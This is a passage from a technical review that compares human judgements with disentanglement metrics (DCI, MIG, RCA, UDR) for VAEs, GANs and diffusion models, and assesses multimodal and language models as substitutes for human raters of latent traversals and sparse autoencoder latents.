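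Researchers could reduce the problem by preregistering their studies, which means publishing their main measure, planned comparisons and exclusion rules before they collect data. If Ross and colleagues had chosen completion rate in advance as their only main measure for the seven MNIST models, they would have had 21 pairs to compare and a threshold of 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. The same difference would then have been clearly significant with no extra participants. Choosing the measure after collecting the data would not have justified correcting for only 21 comparisons, because the researchers could have picked whichever measure gave the best result.

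## Where human judgements and metric scores agree and disagree

A disentanglement metric can replace human testing only if people find models with better scores easier to understand. Checking this requires metric scores and human results for the same models. Ross and colleagues collected both for this purpose. Voynov and Babenko also published scores and human ratings, as did Zhang and colleagues, but both groups said little about how the two relate.

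### Rebuilding scores beside DCI and MIG

Ross and colleagues calculated DCI disentanglement and MIG for the three models that participants used on dSprites and Sinelines.

| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.93 | 55.8 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.20 | 60.1 |
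| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.20 | 23.6 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.87 | 163.5 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.07 | 59.6 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 52.0 |

On both datasets, completion rate and difficulty each rank the models in the same order as DCI and MIG. This is the best evidence that the metrics track something people experience, but it comes from only three models, which have six possible orders, so a random order would match one time in six on each dataset. The match is even less surprising because hardly anyone would have expected the autoencoder to beat the ground-truth model. Assuming the ground-truth model always beats the autoencoder, the VAE would fall between them on both datasets one time in nine by chance.

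Studies would benefit more from adding models than from adding participants. With four models, human and metric rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, just under the usual 5% significance threshold. A study would need about 30 models to reliably detect a moderate rank correlation of 0.5.

The comparison is also partly circular. Ross and colleagues used DCI and MIG to support their assumption about which models were more interpretable, then judged each human task by whether it reproduced that ranking. The rebuilding task did, but the guessing task didn't. With exemplars on Sinelines, the share of correct guesses ranked the models in exactly the reverse of their DCI order. Anyone who trusted the guessing task would conclude that DCI was misleading on this dataset. However, students could name the ground-truth controls but could make no sense of the autoencoder's. This is the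 main reason to trust the rebuilding task instead, and it doesn't depend on any metric.

Measures can also rank the models in the same order but differ greatly in how far apart they place them. The next table shows where the VAE falls on a scale from the autoencoder (0%) to the ground-truth model (100%).

| Measure | dSprites | Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 6% | 12% |
| DCI | 30% | 24% |
| Completion rate | 60% | 59% |
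| Difficulty | 27% | 96% |
| Error AUC | −13% | 93% |

The VAEs score barely higher than the autoencoders on MIG. Yet people rebuilt more than three times as many dSprites targets with the VAE as with the autoencoder, and nearly twice as many Sinelines targets. A small gain near the bottom of the MIG scale may therefore matter more to people than a large gain further up. The exact percentages are uncertain because the differences in completion rate between the VAEs and the other models did not meet the study's strict significance threshold.

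The negative figure for dSprites means that participants had a slightly higher error AUC with the VAE than with the autoencoder. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.3), but the measure may also be responsible. Because it adds up error over time, someone who quickly gives up on an uninterpretable model can end up with a lower total than someone who keeps trying and succeeds. Participants spent an average of 97 seconds per question on the VAE and 81 on the autoencoder. Dividing average error by average time gives about 620 per second for the VAE and 690 for the autoencoder, so the VAE does better on this measure, as expected.

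When response time and the distance participants moved the sliders are included, the five measures give ten orderings of the models across the two datasets, and six of them match DCI's. The Sinelines results include mismatches: participants were faster with the VAE than with the ground-truth model (53 versus 70 seconds) and moved the sliders less, although neither difference was significant. A study that used speed as its main measure would have found no agreement with DCI on either dataset.

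The Sinelines and dSprites VAEs have the same DCI of 0.40, but participants rated the dSprites VAE much harder to use (6.20 versus 4.07). Drawing on comments from think-aloud sessions, Ross and colleagues suggest that the Sinelines VAE may have been easier because it gave people two familiar controls they could use straight away. The student who used it could "quickly figure out" that one control changed the slope of the curve and another its height, and struggled only with the wave. The dSprites VAE had also separated position from shape and rotation, but it spread position over two diagonal controls. This explanation relies on one student per model, and the datasets differ in other ways that could affect difficulty.

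None of the models had a DCI score between 0.40 and 1.00, so the study can't show whether differences in that range matter to people. It therefore gives little guidance for choosing between two fairly well disentangled models.

For MNIST, which has no ground-truth factors, the evidence is indirect. The β-TCVAE improves disentanglement scores on synthetic data, and people rebuilt more digits with it than with an ordinary VAE (0.62 versus 0.40). Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. But they tested only one five-dimensional model per method. Locatello and colleagues found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, so other training runs might have produced a smaller gap.

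### Ratings beside reconstructor accuracy

For GANs, the automatic score closest to a disentanglement metric is reconstructor classification accuracy (RCA). Voynov and Babenko's learned directions had both the highest RCA and the highest mean opinion score on all four datasets, although their lead in the human ratings was only 0.01 on CelebA. This agreement is weaker evidence for RCA than it appears, because the learned directions were trained to have a high RCA.

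Comparing random directions with single dimensions avoids this problem, because neither was trained to raise RCA. In this comparison, the type with the higher RCA was never the one that assessors found more interpretable. Single dimensions had the higher RCA but the lower human score on MNIST and CelebA, though the differences on MNIST were tiny. On ImageNet, random directions had the higher RCA, but assessors strongly preferred single dimensions. On anime faces, assessors rejected every direction of both types.

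The ImageNet results also include the largest disagreement with Direction Variation Naturalness (DVN), which measures whether a change also occurs among real images.

| Score on ImageNet | Random | Single dimensions | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| DVN, all directions | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| DVN, 50 best directions | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Mean opinion score | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

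Random and learned directions both score 0.71 on DVN, but people accepted 19% of the random ones and 69% of the learned ones. The DVN scores remain almost equal when only the 50 highest-scoring directions in each group are compared. This may be because a direction can divide real photographs consistently even when it changes more than one thing. If a direction makes pictures darker and also moves the camera closer, a classifier can sort real photographs by that combination, but an assessor would have to reject it as mixed. DVN agreed better with human ratings on MNIST, where the learned directions scored higher on both.

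In the cleanest comparison, an experiment on MNIST, Voynov and Babenko kept the dataset, the GAN and the number of directions the same and varied λ, the weight that training gives to the reconstructor's estimate of the step size.

| λ | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean opinion score | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

RCA was 0.88 with λ at both 0 and 0.25, but the human score rose from 0.27 to 0.47, or from about 17 to 30 interpretable directions out of 64. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance differences in which directions the method found are unlikely to explain all of it.

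A more likely explanation is that RCA can't detect one kind of failure. Without the step-size term, some directions turned every image into the same fixed image. A reconstructor can easily recognise such a direction, even though it doesn't correspond to any property of a digit. When λ was 2, many directions did the same thing, such as zooming, which made them hard to tell apart, and RCA fell as it should. Across the five settings, RCA's rank correlation with the human scores was only about 0.36, and choosing the setting with the highest RCA would have given a human score of 0.35 instead of 0.47.

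### When the number of directions or the dataset changes

In another experiment, Voynov and Babenko trained their method on BigGAN with different numbers of directions. At first sight, the results suggest that RCA and interpretability are opposed.

| Directions | 15 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mean opinion score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
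| Interpretable directions | 5 | 9 | 23 | 68 | 83 |

RCA falls steadily while the human score mostly rises, but the number of directions affects both scores, for different reasons. A reconstructor has a harder task choosing among 120 directions than among 15. Chance accounts for little of this, since random guesses would be right 7% of the time with 15 directions and 1% with 120. The larger set also contains more directions that resemble one another.

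The human score rises for a different reason. According to Voynov and Babenko, a small set of directions makes the reconstructor's task so easy that training no longer pushes the directions to separate properties from one another. A direction can then change several properties at once and still look different from the other 14.

The same experiment on MNIST supports this reading. RCA also fell there as the number of directions grew from 16 to 128, but the human score ended slightly lower, at 0.46 compared with 0.50. If directions with a lower RCA were generally better, the human score should have risen. A fairer test would train reconstructors on sets of equal size, for example 15 directions drawn at random from the 120.

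Comparisons between datasets have a similar problem. These are Zhang and colleagues' results for diffusion models, with the number of interpretable directions estimated as the mean opinion score times the number of directions.

| Dataset | Directions | RCA | Mean opinion score | Interpretable directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 0.77 | 0.52 | about 17 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.36 | about 46 |
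| Dog faces | 256 | 0.87 | 0.31 | about 79 |
| CelebA faces | 256 | 0.93 | 0.28 | about 72 |

The two scores rank the datasets in opposite orders. The same is true of the learned GAN directions, for which RCA falls from anime faces to CelebA to MNIST to ImageNet while the human score rises. Each reversal had a 1 in 24 probability of occurring by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain both.

However, the datasets differ in much more than RCA. In the diffusion study, the number of directions, image size, traversal range and type of reconstructor all changed. Large colour pictures give a reconstructor more details to recognise, which can raise RCA, but they also give a direction more properties to change at once, which can lower the human score. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately learned more directions than they expected to be cleanly separable, which lowers the share that people accept.

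Unlike the share of interpretable directions, their estimated number mostly rises with RCA, with only the last two datasets out of order. Those two have the same number of directions and the same image size, so they are the fairest comparison. Their human scores differ by 0.03, less than one standard error, so the diffusion results are weak evidence for any relationship, positive or negative. They do show that an RCA of 0.93 on one dataset is no reason to expect a larger share of interpretable directions than an RCA of 0.77 on another.

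### Scores that don't match the traversals

Some researchers have compared metric scores with their own impressions of traversals. These impressions are weaker evidence than outsiders' ratings, because the researchers know the scores and often have a view about the metric.

In *β-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the original β-VAE results, including those on dSprites. Their convolutional models often scored close to 100% on the β-VAE metric with four factors and about 90% with all five. But after inspecting traversals from models with nearly perfect scores, they judged that generally only two of the five dimensions had learned a factor well, and that even those two might be mixed.

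Other results in the same work suggest that high β-VAE scores are easy to get. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler linear method that finds the directions along which the images vary most, averaged 89% with four factors. The researchers' β-VAE that used β = 4 and a simpler, non-convolutional network had the same average.

The choice of factors also made a large difference to the score. The original β-VAE work left out shape, probably because the model struggled with it. When Fil and colleagues included shape, the average score for the same β-VAE fell from 89% to 75%. Someone looking at the traversals would see that the shape hardly changes, whether or not the metric includes it.

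Fil and colleagues write that the metric's very high scores "do not correlate well with human judgement". They did not calculate a correlation or recruit raters, so this is their own reading of the traversals. It is still a useful warning, because when a score is near 100%, it should be clear what most of the dimensions do.

Duan and colleagues found a similar mismatch with the FactorVAE score, which was almost the same for a β-TCVAE (0.774) and a β-VAE (0.751). UDR, their metric based on agreement between models, was clearly higher for the β-VAE (0.607) than for the β-TCVAE (0.444). After inspecting the traversals, the researchers also considered the β-VAE more disentangled. They also used UDR to rank models trained on car images without a full set of factor labels. A model with a high score had traversals with consistent meanings, while one with a low score was hard to interpret.

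These examples favour UDR, but Duan and colleagues designed it, and their figure shows both scores above each set of traversals. UDR can also give high scores to models that look tidy only because they leave out factors. The comparison would be much more convincing if outsiders ranked the traversals in shuffled order without seeing the scores, which would take little extra work.

### Why the results differ

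Some disagreements follow from what a metric or a human test rewards, so they would remain even with perfect raters and unlimited data.

Duplicate directions are the simplest case in which human judgements and metric scores can disagree. Suppose a method learns 120 directions that form 60 identical pairs, and each direction has a clear effect. Assessors who judge them one at a time could accept all of them, for a mean opinion score of 1.0. The reconstructor could identify the pair but would have to guess between its two members, so RCA would be 0.5. On BigGAN, where RCA was 0.85 with 120 directions, 18 identical pairs would account for all the errors. In the rebuilding task, a duplicate slider would probably do little harm, because participants could use either one. MIG would fall, but DCI disentanglement might not. Whether duplicates are a fault depends on whether the user wants a short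 list of controls or only clear ones.

Rotated axes can produce the opposite error, a perfect score for dimensions that look mixed. Let x and y be the horizontal and vertical positions of an object, with equal spread, and suppose a model has learned axes turned by 30 degrees:

u = 0.87x + 0.5y and v = −0.5x + 0.87y.

Both sliders, u and v, move the object at a slant. The β-VAE score compares pairs of images that share one factor. If they share x, only y differs, and on average u differs by 0.5 times the difference in y and v by 0.87 times. If they share y, u differs more than v. A linear classifier can therefore always identify which position is fixed. The FactorVAE score doesn't detect the mixture either, since u varies least when x is fixed and v varies least when y is fixed. Both scores can reach 100%, while MIG and DCI would normally be lower because each dimension carries information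 about both positions.

This could explain the high scores for mixed traversals that Fil et al. and Duan et al. observed, although neither group tested this explanation. If the angle were exactly 45 degrees, u and v would vary equally in both cases, and neither score could separate the two positions.

Rotating the latent axes may lower human ratings less than it lowers DCI scores. An assessor who sees an object slide diagonally might label the change "position" and mark it interpretable. But the same movement is awkward for reaching a target, as the student with the dSprites VAE found. A rating and a rebuilding task can therefore give different results for the same pair of dimensions, and a metric can then match only one of them.

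A third cause is that people perceive some recorded factors more easily than others. DCI gives every dimension of the ground-truth models of Ross and colleagues a perfect score, so it can't distinguish shape, which participants in the guessing task nearly always got right, from rotation, which they could hardly judge. Even in the rebuilding task, participants didn't finish a quarter of the dSprites targets with a model whose DCI and MIG were both 1.00.

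People can also recognise a change that a metric misses because the change isn't on any list of factors. Voynov and Babenko looked at pictures to find the direction that removes the background, and ImageNet has no recorded factor for this change. On a dataset with recorded factors, DCI would give almost no weight to a dimension that changed only an unrecorded property, however clear the change looked. Metrics that don't use recorded factors, such as UDR and RCA, avoid this problem.

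Averaging can also hide differences that a user would notice immediately. For example, two models could each have five equally important dimensions, with disentanglement scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the first model and 0.4 for every dimension in the second. Both would have a DCI of 0.40, but users would have two reliable controls in the first and none in the second. The two VAEs with a DCI of 0.40 may not follow this pattern, but the students' comments suggest a difference of this kind. Researchers could reveal it by publishing the score of each dimension, and could then compare those scores with human answers about the same dimensions. A study of five-dimensional models would also have five data points per model instead of one.

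### Comparisons in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have proposed ways to address some of these problems, mostly with more automatic measures. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* addresses the problem of rotated axes. Its method looks for "cliffs", which are sharp jumps in the density of latent values, and encourages them to line up with single dimensions. In one illustration, a cliff is obvious in the distribution of one dimension but almost disappears when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. The paper reports that the method outperforms its rivals on all the disentanglement benchmarks used.

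The paper also argues that people often find it natural to divide a continuous range into steps, as when they speak of red and blue although colour varies continuously. A human study could test whether the cliffs fall where people see such boundaries. The benchmark scores can't show this, because they measure how well dimensions match recorded factors.

*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) addresses scientific data for which researchers know only some of the factors, such as certain physical properties of galaxies. Its model ties one latent dimension to each known factor and lets the remaining dimensions mix everything else, so that reconstructions stay accurate. The paper also proposes a correlation-based metric, with a maximum of 1, that doesn't require training a separate model. A high score would be encouraging for an astronomer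 who wants to vary a known property, but it wouldn't mean that the astronomer could interpret the whole model, since the remaining dimensions can stay entangled.

Lang and colleagues compared older metrics with their own index, which is designed for data without known factors. If the older metrics give high scores to slanted dimensions or don't measure properties that people see, a new index that agrees with them may have the same faults. Agreement between metrics therefore can't replace a comparison with human answers.

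*Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between disentanglement and interpretability in systems that suggest items such as films or books. However, it measured interpretability with adapted versions of LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output, so the correlation is between two automatic measures. If the adapted scores are higher for dimensions that depend on only a few inputs, they may measure much the same property as the disentanglement metrics, and that alone would produce some correlation.

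The same study also tried to reproduce earlier results and found this difficult without the ground-truth factors used in the original work. Its scores for recommendation quality were within 10% of the published ones on a film dataset but differed by up to 43% on a dataset of children's books. Disentanglement had no consistent, statistically significant correlation with recommendation quality.

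## Multimodal models in place of human raters

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images and text and answers in text. Researchers can ask one to describe thousands of traversals without recruiting human raters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that such automation assumes manual analysis is the bottleneck. A model can replace human raters only if its answers match theirs, including on the dimensions that people find hard.

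### From a traversal to a description

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, trained an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE on each of three datasets: MNIST, dSprites and Shapes3D. Each model had six latent dimensions, which makes 54 traversal rows. Their method works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point and vary one dimension from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.6, which gives a row of 11 images.
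2. Show the row to GPT-4-vision, a multimodal model from OpenAI, and ask what changes and how.
3. Ask several times, and calculate how similar the answers are to one another in meaning. The average over all pairs of answers is the certainty score.
4. If the certainty score reaches a threshold, output the answer that is most similar to the others. If not, report that there is no clear explanation.

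The method assumes that a clear pattern produces consistent answers. To check this, the researchers labelled a row "clear" if a person could see a pattern in it. The certainty score had an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen clear row would score higher than a randomly chosen unclear one 97% of the time. At the chosen threshold of 0.7434, the method rejected every unclear row and about 6% of the clear ones.

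These results are less impressive than they look because most of the rows were clear. The published figures fit only one split of the 54 rows, with 49 clear and 5 unclear. A program that called every row clear would have an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the method. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same labels they tested it on. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, but it was still calculated with only five unclear rows.

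A description with a high certainty score can also be wrong. GPT-4-vision often mistook other changes for changes in colour, and was not sensitive to size, position or orientation, which account for four of the five varying factors in dSprites. In one example, it described a change in the wall's orientation as a change in background colour, and the answer passed the threshold. When a dimension mixed several factors, GPT-4-vision typically named only one. This is a serious error in a test of disentanglement because it makes a mixed dimension look disentangled, although mixing also tended to lower the certainty score.

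Two human annotators each wrote two reference descriptions of every row, and the researchers compared the AI descriptions with these four texts using BLEU, BERTScore and two similar measures. The scores barely distinguish useful descriptions from useless ones. LLaVA-1.5, another multimodal model, could describe the images but could not identify which property was changing. Yet for the β-TCVAE trained on MNIST, it had a higher BLEU than GPT-4-vision (0.099 versus 0.040, on a scale from 0 to 1) and almost the same BERTScore (0.864 versus 0.863). Zhu and colleagues did not report any human ratings of the AI descriptions.

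### What LatentExplainer adds to the prompt

Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, extended the method to diffusion models and to three newer multimodal models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their main addition was to describe in the prompt how the generative model is supposed to behave. For a model designed to be disentangled, they make two rows that vary the same dimension, changing another dimension before the second row. They tell the multimodal model that both rows show the same pattern despite other variations, and ask it to describe the pattern in one sentence or reply "No clear explanation".

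The table gives GPT-4o's BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for descriptions of β-TCVAE dimensions.

| Dataset | GPT-4o alone | Without the added statement | Without the certainty score | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 5.51 | 5.41 | 16.99 | 25.40 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 11.09 | 6.14 | 21.95 | 29.93 |
| dSprites | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.16 | 12.55 |

The added statement accounts for most of the improvement, and the certainty score lowered BLEU on dSprites. BERTScore also rose on all three datasets, but by much less, for example from 89.2 to 91.9 on Shapes3D.

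Three students wrote the reference descriptions after seeing the same images and prompts as the AI models. If they also read the added statement, they had information that GPT-4o did not have when used alone, which would exaggerate the benefit of the full method. The option to write "No clear explanation" can also raise the scores, because a model's answer matches the reference word for word when both use that phrase. The students' judgements of which rows had a clear pattern were also used to set the certainty threshold, this time 0.2617. As in the earlier study, the published scores come from automatic text comparisons, and no people rated the finished descriptions.

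This prompt has a more basic problem as a test of disentanglement. It states that a dimension has the same effect in both rows, when the test should determine whether it does. Without that statement, GPT-4o tended to answer "No clear explanation" or to describe a change that fitted only one row. *LatentExplainer* treats these answers as failures, but they would be correct for a dimension whose effect depends on the starting point. The method is therefore better suited to describing dimensions that have already passed a consistency test.

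### Image similarity in the two-choice test

Tests with right answers avoid the difficulty of comparing sentences. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the test in which people choose which of two photographs strongly activates a unit. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already tried this with several similarity measures, partly because the human study had cost $12,000.

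The newer version uses DreamSim, an image-similarity measure that its developers adjusted to match human judgements. For a photograph q, it calculates

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻),

where s is the average similarity to a set of examples, E⁺ contains the strongly activating examples and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. With q⁺ as the correct photograph and q⁻ as the other, the probability of a correct choice is

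p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α controls how quickly the probability rises with the difference. The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had already tested. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 questions.

Across the 767 units from the human study, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of around 0.82 that random variation in the human answers allows. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

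Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict new human results. In each of two networks, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them with 236 people. Participants did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with a correlation of 0.85. A successful prediction is better evidence than a match with existing data. However, the experiment tested only units from the two extremes, which tends to raise the correlation.

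Elimination can raise the score, just as it can help people choose correctly. Colin and colleagues found that participants did better than chance even when the strongly activating examples were almost uninformative. Suppose that both photographs have a similarity of 0.4 to such examples, but the wrong one has a similarity of 0.7 to the weakly activating examples and the correct one only 0.3. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.1 and Δ(q⁻) is −0.3, so the formula favours the correct photograph by elimination. The correlation of 0.80 shows that the score predicts how people do on the test, but some of that agreement may come from elimination rather than understanding. Repeating the calculation with uninformative examples would show how much.

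This matters when researchers apply the score to models that people haven't tested. Across 835 vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between task performance and interpretability in their human tests, but they tested only six models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

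### Language models and the odd text out

Paulo and Belrose took an odd-one-out test on sparse autoencoder latents themselves and gave the same test to language models. Across 56 latents, the rank correlation between human accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 0.85. They also compared other automatic methods with the human results, using ordinary rather than rank correlations.

| Automatic method | Correlation with human accuracy |
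|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet finds the odd text out | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, a small model, finds the odd text out | 0.64 |
| A model uses a written description to judge highlighted words | 0.69 |
| A model uses a written description to judge whole texts | 0.50 |
| A small model compares the texts' overall similarity | 0.48 |

The two methods that use written descriptions resemble the usual systems, which, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), have a language model describe a latent, then score how well the description predicts where the latent is active. These two methods have weaker correlations partly because the tasks being compared differ. A poor description can also give a clear latent a low score, which can't happen when the test uses no description.

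A model that agrees closely with one person may agree less with others. On a smaller set of 40 latents, Claude's ratings correlated at 0.86 with one human rater's and 0.69 with another's, while the two humans' ratings correlated at 0.87 with each other. These figures are rough because each latent had only three to five questions.

The larger language models also agreed with one another more than with people. Claude and QwQ 32b had a correlation of 0.91 with each other, but their correlations with the human results were 0.84 and 0.78, respectively. Some of this gap is due to noise, since people answered 10 to 20 questions per latent and the models answered 100. If the models also share mistakes, a vote among several of them won't correct those mistakes.

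A language model could find a pattern that no person would notice, and so call a latent interpretable when it isn't. Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly did better than the language models, and took this as a sign that the models weren't relying on convoluted patterns. This is reassuring about the average latent, but the models could still have done better than people on a few. The study also used text and models that newer ones have since surpassed, so its result may not hold for stronger models given images.

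### Tests of newer models

More recent studies have compared newer AI raters with people, but on tasks other than describing VAE traversals. Current models may not share GPT-4-vision's trouble with position and orientation, but these studies don't settle the question.

*C²R* (2026), which presents a training method for sparse autoencoders, had three people repeat GPT-5-mini's task of explaining each of 30 latents and then predicting where it would be active. The human and AI answers matched in 97.3% of cases, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. This can happen when most answers are easy and most latents have similar scores, because a few disagreements can then change the latents' ranking. The paper treats both figures as support for replacing people with GPT-5-mini, but the correlation is more relevant to anyone who wants to know which latents are easier to understand.

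In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used a task closer to a traversal. They changed internal features of an image generator and asked annotators to choose a label for the result, usually with the original image next to it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 multimodal model, then answered the same questions. In four of the five experiments that had three human annotators, the model agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

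The exception was an experiment that tested whether a change could remove the identity of a baseball bat but keep its shape. People agreed with one another 79% of the time, but the AI model agreed with them only 49% of the time. Of 114 stick-like objects that the annotators no longer recognised as bats, the model labelled 53 as clear bats. The change's apparent success rate was 87.5% with human labels but 37.5% with AI labels. High agreement between human raters therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI rater will do well.

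The AI labels still led to the same conclusion in every comparison about which change worked better. An AI rater may therefore be good enough to rank two methods that differ greatly, even when its estimate of how well each one works is far off. Relying on one is riskier when the difference is small. In another experiment, the gap between two methods in how often they destroyed an object shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points with AI labels and was no longer statistically significant.

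*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* reports a similar pattern for videos. The study used a multimodal model to find factors in unlabelled videos of people talking and compared the model's labels with human ones on 100 samples. Accuracy was 100% for sex and 84% for hair colour, but 72% for lighting and 63% for shirt colour. On two synthetic datasets, rankings of disentanglement methods based on the model's labels were almost identical to those based on the true labels. This makes the model a promising substitute for missing factor labels, but the resulting disentanglement scores don't measure whether people understand a dimension.

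### Human data for calibration

To calibrate an AI rater for traversals, people and the AI model would need to judge the same rows, with many more unclear and mixed dimensions than in the 2024 studies. GPT-4-vision's certainty score rejected all five unclear rows, but that result is statistically compatible with accepting up to about 45% of such rows in the long run. With 60 unclear rows and no mistakes, that limit would fall to about 5%. Random directions would be an easy way to get difficult cases, but people would need to rate them too, since some have effects that people recognise.

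Each row would also need several independent human raters, so that researchers could compare human–AI agreement with agreement between people. They should report both figures separately for clear, mixed and unclear rows. Suppose an AI rater matches people on all 90 clear dimensions but only 5 of 10 mixed ones. Its overall agreement would be 95%, even though it would do no better than chance at judging whether a mixed dimension is acceptable.

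Labeling a dimension clear or unclear doesn't show whether its description is correct. Researchers could test this by giving the AI descriptions to new participants and asking them to pick the matching change from several images, as Schwettmann and colleagues did with names written by people. Including human descriptions of the same dimensions would show whether the AI descriptions are as useful.

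The threshold needs to be tested on rows that weren't used to set it, and tested again whenever the AI model, prompt or similarity measure changes. The two 2024 studies used thresholds of 0.7434 and 0.2617, so a value from one set-up can't be assumed to work in another. New human data would also be needed if developers trained generative models to score well with an AI rater, because the training could raise scores by exploiting the rater's mistakes without making the dimensions any clearer to people.
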